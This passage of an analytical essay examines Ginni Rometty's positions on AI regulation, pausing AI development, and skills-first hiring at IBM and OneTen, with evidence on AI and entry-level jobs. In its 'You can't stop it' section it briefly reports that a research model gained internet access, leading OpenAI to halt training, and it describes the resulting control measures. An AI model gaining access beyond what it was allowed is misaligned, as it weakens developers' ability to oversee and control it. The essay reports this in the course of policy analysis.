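Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Rometty had told the Associated Press that it was "impossible to regulate the technology itself". When she approved of the AI Act in the Aurora Live interview, she may have been referring to its rules on uses.

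The Act applies less clearly to laboratory work, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption could cover incidents like the one OpenAI had in September.

### The case against rules on models

Montgomery told the senators that regulating AI separately from its applications would be "a serious error". Requiring a licence for a model adds a cost to every use of it, even recommending restaurants. Small developers would find this cost hardest to afford, and having fewer of them would give the largest companies more power. Rometty worried about such dominance, as did Montgomery (2023), who argued in The Hill against both creating a new agency and letting a few large companies keep control of the technology to themselves.

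A threshold deals with part of this problem. The heaviest European duties fall on developers of the largest models, who can best afford them. A small company that builds a restaurant guide on one of those models does not have to repeat the tests, though its costs may still rise if the developer charges more or releases the model later.

Rules on models can also become outdated quickly. In March 2023, no system "more powerful than GPT-4" was on sale, but a permanent rule in those words would now cover models that anyone can download. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of it, which is why the Commission can adjust its threshold.

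But lists of uses also go out of date. Montgomery said that a risk-based approach would cover even unforeseen developments, yet she also wanted clear guidance on which uses are high-risk, which someone has to update. The European draft of 2021 covered AI for hiring and credit scoring and still needed a new chapter for general-purpose models. Both kinds of rule need updating, so this objection does not favour Rometty's side. The objection about cost does favour it, at least for small models and harmless products, but is much weaker for faults that only the developer of a powerful model can find and fix.

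### "You can't stop it"

Rometty told Masters of Scale that once AI has started, "it's impossible to slow down". OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). After a research model gained internet access, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

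A leading developer can therefore stop, and rivals did not overwhelm OpenAI, since it released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But the September halt lasted eleven days, bound no other company and ended when OpenAI chose. A general halt is much harder because every leading developer, in China as well as the United States, would have to stop at about the same time. Each would also need a way to check on the others, since any one of them could gain by continuing in secret. Nobody has tried this. Rometty may still be right about the industry as a whole, although she was wrong about a single company.

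The pause letter's signatories cited human cloning and the editing of inheritable human genes as technologies that society had held back. Those restraints have mostly lasted, although a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. They are easier to maintain than restraints on AI, because far less money depends on cloning people.

AI is easier to control in one respect, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. A government can therefore regulate the technology by regulating the chips. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, five months before Rometty said that regulating the technology itself was impossible.

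American legislators now want to regulate the models as well. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, each of which would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. In 2023, IBM asked for no new agency and for federal law to override state laws on the same concerns. All three proposals would instead create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

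None of the three proposals is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, although Montgomery had told the senators that AI needed no new liability framework. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

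## Augmentation, jobs and new skills

Rometty counts confidence in the future as part of trust, and for most people that confidence depends largely on work. In 2017, years before ChatGPT, she said at a Bloomberg conference in New York that AI would completely replace "a very small percentage" of jobs but would change 100% of them, as BenefitsPRO reported. She complained of "fear-mongering" about AI and wanted American education "fundamentally revamped".

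In 2019 she repeated the 100% figure to Quartz and warned that technology would move faster than people's skills. In her own Fortune article that year, she promised only that AI "won't replace all" jobs. She was about to lobby Congress to let students use work-study money for jobs at private companies, Pell Grants for part-time skills courses, and federal loans for apprenticeships and other training outside degree programmes. The Pell Grant request has been partly met, since the grants expand to short training programmes in 2026, according to *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026).

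Her forecast covers only jobs that disappear completely, so it is less comforting than it sounds. If AI augments workers so that 70 people can do the work of 100, the job still exists, but 30 people have lost theirs. Rometty said in 2019 that wider use of AI had allowed IBM, which she then led, to shrink its global human resources department by 30%, according to Packt Hub.

### After ChatGPT

In March 2023, Rometty repeated to Masters of Scale that the purpose of AI was to augment people, and recalled having said it would change all jobs. At Goldman Sachs in May, she made the forecast again, saying AI "could change all jobs". She mentioned routine work, memorisation and data gathering, but did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. People Matters asked her directly about job displacement in *'Technology must augment humanity'*, an interview that seems to date from 2024. She answered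 that augmentation was the purpose of every technology, and suggested questions for companies to discuss, such as whether AI was benefiting a few people at the expense of many.

Rometty's emphasis changed more than her view. In 2017 she dismissed much of the fear about AI, but by November 2023 she was citing people's fear for their jobs as a reason to act. She also said more about who gains, telling Masters of Scale that with new technology "a few can make more, and a lot can make less". This concession matters because AI can augment workers and still lower their pay if it makes a job so easy that many more people can do it. ChatGPT did not prompt her to stop short of "a very small percentage", since she had already used softer wording in 2019.

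### Skills-first hiring at IBM

Rometty's remedy is skills-first hiring, which means hiring, paying and promoting people for what they can do and learn, without requiring a degree the job does not need. She says she came to the idea by accident in 2012. IBM could not find enough cybersecurity staff, although 12 million Americans were out of work. She then walked into a meeting about a school IBM was helping in a poor part of Brooklyn. The school had no entrance test and worked with a community college so students could earn a two-year associate degree alongside their high school diploma. IBM advised on the curriculum and offered mentors, internships and the chance of a job. This model, called P-TECH, had more than 550 business partners by 2019.

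When Rometty asked about the students a year later, her staff said the students were doing very well but IBM had hired about five of them. Every vacancy required a university degree or a PhD. IBM then spent about five years rewriting its job requirements around skills. It put willingness to learn ahead of the skills a candidate already had, because skills were changing fast. Later it applied the same approach to promotion and pay across the company.

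Rometty told Masters of Scale that the share of IBM jobs requiring a degree fell from 95% to 50%. She told Goldman Sachs that 15% of the people IBM hired in her last year had no four-year degree. These figures suggest that dropping IBM's degree requirements affected who it hired much less than it might seem. If half of IBM's hiring was for jobs that no longer required a degree, about 70% of the people it hired for those jobs had one anyway.

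She also said that recruits without degrees performed as well as graduates, took more training and stayed longer, and that 74% of them went on to get a degree. These are her own figures. They are plausible, but IBM had helped to teach the Brooklyn students and could watch them work as interns before offering them a job. Their success shows that a company can find good people without relying on degrees if it puts in that effort, but an employer that only drops the degree requirement from its job adverts should not expect the same results.

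Rometty's estimate of how many jobs ask for an unnecessary degree varies between half and almost three quarters, but the problem is real. In *Skills-Based Hiring*, Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) found that 76% of job adverts for logisticians required a bachelor's degree, while only 46% of working logisticians had one.

### "About everyone now"

In November 2023 Rometty told Thier that skills-first hiring had reached two turning points. The first was the murder of George Floyd in 2020, after which companies wanted to do something about racism and could offer people better jobs. The second was generative AI. She said everyone would now have to change their skills, so skills-first hiring was no longer only for underrepresented groups and had "become about everyone now".

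She had reached this view at IBM while bringing in people without degrees and retraining a very large existing workforce. She realised that both groups needed the same thing. She did not want people to see skills-first hiring as "just a DEI initiative" (diversity, equity and inclusion). She expected generative AI to make collaboration, judgment and critical thinking more valuable, and pointed out that people often learn these without a degree.

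Rometty also believes that democracy depends on access to good jobs. She told Thier that people believe in democracy when they think it will give them a better future, and that many now doubt it will. At Goldman Sachs, she said that a society without that prospect would vote for something other than democracy. She reasons that about 65% of Americans, and by her figure 80% of Black Americans, have no college degree, so a country that reserves its good jobs for graduates gives most people little to look forward to.

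Researchers can test whether AI is changing the skills that jobs need, whether employers hire different people once they stop asking for degrees, and whether people with poor prospects turn against democracy. Rometty offered no evidence for the last of these claims. The rest of her argument is a hope that skills-first hiring will improve enough lives to change how people feel about their political system. Even if she is right about why people lose faith in democracy, this could only work on a very large scale.

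### Who got hired

So far, dropping degree requirements has changed very few hires. Sigelman and colleagues, from the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, used a database of 65 million American workers' careers to compare whom large employers hired before and after they dropped a degree requirement from 11,300 roles. The share of recruits without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points in those roles, but only 3.6% of all roles had dropped the requirement. Multiplying the two figures gives the additional hires without degrees as about 0.13% of all hires, or roughly 97,000 of the 77 million people hired each year.

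Even this may overstate the effect. Companies often drop degree requirements when workers are scarce, and they might have hired more people without degrees at such times anyway.

Firms varied widely around the average. In 37% of them, the change was real and lasting, and they hired 18% more people without degrees into the roles concerned. Another 45% changed their adverts but did not noticeably change whom they hired. The remaining 18% made progress and then slipped back. Founding members of Rometty's coalition, OneTen, appear in all three groups. Walmart, General Motors and Target made lasting changes, Bank of America changed its adverts but not noticeably its hiring, and Nike and Delta Air Lines slipped back.

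Sigelman and colleagues do support Rometty on what happens after a successful hire. At the firms that made lasting changes, the retention rate for workers without degrees was ten percentage points higher than for their colleagues with degrees. Workers without degrees who moved into the newly opened roles earned 25% more on average. However, workers without degrees may stay because other employers still turn them away.

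Rao and colleagues found a similarly small effect in a 2026 report that OneTen itself co-published. Among the more than 1,000 large American employers they analysed, those that removed degree requirements increased the share of recruits with certificates or other non-degree credentials by only two percentage points.

In a survey described in SkillsRight's *Stronger by Design* (2026), 86% of hiring managers viewed skills-first hiring favourably, but only about a third said their teams practised it consistently. They had trouble defining and testing skills and feared making a bad hire. Sigelman and colleagues point out that managers compare candidates with each other, so a degree can still decide who gets hired after the requirement is dropped. BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College* reports that 76% of employers prefer candidates with a bachelor's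 degree even for jobs that do not require one.

### OneTen and its million jobs

OneTen began in December 2020 with 37 companies. According to Bank of America's *Top Business Leaders Launch OneTen, Will Create 1 Million Jobs* (2020), its members aimed to train and then hire or promote one million Black Americans without four-year degrees into jobs that could support a family, all within ten years.

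OneTen fell behind in its first year, when members reported 17,000 hires and 4,000 promotions, according to Employee Benefit News' *Group aiming to hire 1 million Black workers created 21,000 jobs*. Its goal required an average of 100,000 a year. The total reached 122,000 by the end of 2023, as OneTen announced, and 158,000 by the end of 2024, according to OneTen's *Delivering a Skills-First Future* (2025). After four of the ten years, the coalition was 16% of the way to its goal. It added only about 36,000 in 2024 and would have needed about 140,000 in each of the remaining six years.

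The totals are also a generous measure of what OneTen achieved. Member companies report the numbers themselves, and the count includes promotions. Employers as large as Walmart would have hired and promoted many Black workers without degrees anyway, and nobody has estimated how many of the 158,000 owe their jobs to the coalition. The coalition has also shrunk, from the 75 member companies Rometty cited in May 2023 to "50+" in the report for 2024.

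In April 2026 OneTen renamed itself SkillsRight. It now describes its work as helping employers put skills-first hiring into practice, and Rometty's co-chair, Ken Frazier, said in the announcement that it serves "all overlooked talent" (SkillsRight, 2026). Its report on 2025 gives no total for hires and promotions and does not mention the million. In the report, Rometty and Frazier write that lasting change takes more than removing degree requirements, which the independent evidence had shown two years earlier.

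The new mission fits Rometty's argument that skills-first hiring is for everyone. But the old one had a number, a deadline and a defined group of people, so outsiders could see that it was failing. It will be much harder to tell whether SkillsRight succeeds.

### AI and the first job

Rometty's argument also depends on what AI does to the jobs people are trying to get. Early evidence suggests that beginners are hurt most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. In the most exposed occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and young people fared better where workers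 mainly use it to augment their work.

Recent findings support Rometty's view that it matters how companies choose to use AI, but they also suggest that many are not choosing augmentation. A Korn Ferry report found that 37% of organisations planned to replace early-career roles with AI, according to *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that more chief executives in the Business Roundtable's survey for the last quarter of 2025 expected to cut staff than to add them, as in the previous two surveys.

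IBM quotes the Budget Lab at Yale as calling concerns about AI displacing today's workers "largely speculative". This is compatible with job losses among young people in exposed occupations, because they are a small part of the workforce and their losses could easily be too small to show in a national average. Other causes, such as high interest rates and overhiring by technology companies after the pandemic, may explain some of the decline. But models have improved a great deal since these studies, so a small effect in 2025 is weak evidence of a small effect now.

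Rometty told People Matters that two studies had found generative AI to be an equaliser for lower-skilled workers. She did not name them, but *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) fits the description. In it, an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices resolved 34% more, while the most experienced agents improved little. However, making beginners more productive does not necessarily get more of them hired, because a company with a fixed number of customer complaints needs fewer people if its beginners work faster.

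Fore reports that unemployment among young American graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, close to its highest in more than a decade outside the pandemic. Rometty was therefore right that the problem would reach people with degrees. But graduate unemployment could also hurt the people without degrees whom she first wanted to help. Skills-first hiring spread when employers were short of workers. If graduates cannot find work, employers will have more of them to choose from, and candidates without degrees may have a worse chance of being hired.

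### IBM after Rometty

IBM has cut some jobs because of AI and created others. According to SHRM, Rometty's successor, Arvind Krishna, said in 2023 that the company would slow or pause hiring for roles AI could take over, and expected AI to replace up to 30% of certain functions. An AI agent now handles 94% of routine questions to IBM's human resources department, which Rometty had already shrunk.

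In October 2025 Krishna said that IBM would probably hire more college graduates over the next year than it had in the past few years. About a week later IBM announced thousands of job cuts. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would affect a "low single-digit percentage" of a workforce of about 270,000, and that new hiring would keep the American headcount roughly flat. IBM did not blame AI for them, and said it needed people with the right skills.

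In February 2026 IBM said it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States, including of software developers. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, conceded that AI can now do many of the tasks that used to define such roles, so IBM rewrote the jobs. Junior developers will spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. Junior human resources staff will step in when a chatbot falls short instead of answering every question. LaMoreaux argued that companies that stop hiring beginners will run short of middle managers and have to poach them at greater cost.

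This is the best example of augmentation in practice since Rometty left, because IBM changed the work to suit both the person and the machine. She had learned from Watson that companies must do this. But it is still a plan, and Fore's report gives no starting number, so tripling could mean hundreds or thousands of jobs. Krishna's promise was also about college graduates, and nothing in it suggests that IBM will hire more people without degrees.

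### If AI learns the new skills too

In her 2019 article, Rometty listed AI, cybersecurity, digital design and software development as fields where good jobs were growing. Generative AI now writes software and produces designs. Someone who followed her advice and learned routine coding learned a skill that IBM has since largely automated.

Retraining is worthwhile only if the new skill stays useful for long enough. A year of study is a good investment if it leads to ten years of better-paid work, and probably a bad one if AI can do that work within two. Rometty herself had said that technology would advance faster than skills. Workers can study again, but each round takes time and money, which people with families and low pay can least spare. She told People Matters that "the onus is on individuals" to keep learning throughout their working lives, which leaves them with most of the risk that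 a new skill won't stay useful.

The best reply is that she recommended hiring for willingness to learn, not for one particular skill, and that willingness is useful whatever the next tool is. Someone also still has to decide what AI should do and check the result. Employers seem to agree. In IBM's (2026) survey of 1,500 heads of human resources, 71% named the ability to supervise, check and override AI as the workforce's most essential skill. People may also prefer a human in some jobs, such as nursing or teaching, however capable the software becomes.

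Judgment is hard to learn without practice, though. Junior lawyers and programmers learn to recognise mistakes by doing the routine work that companies now give to AI. In a companion survey of 8,800 employees, 60% worried that AI was eroding their skills, and they most often named critical thinking as the skill in decline. The economist Julia Coronado made a similar point to reporters, asking how companies would prepare people for mid-career jobs if AI took the entry-level ones. Rewriting entry-level jobs, as IBM has done, is one answer if enough other employers do the same.

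AI may also learn to check AI's work. Even then, people could find work, because computing power is limited and companies would use it where it earns the most. Wages are the harder problem, because if software can do an hour's work for two dollars, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more for it. Retraining might then keep people employed without giving them the family-supporting pay that OneTen set out to provide. Rometty's proposals address how workers can qualify for good jobs, so they would help little if there were too few of those jobs.
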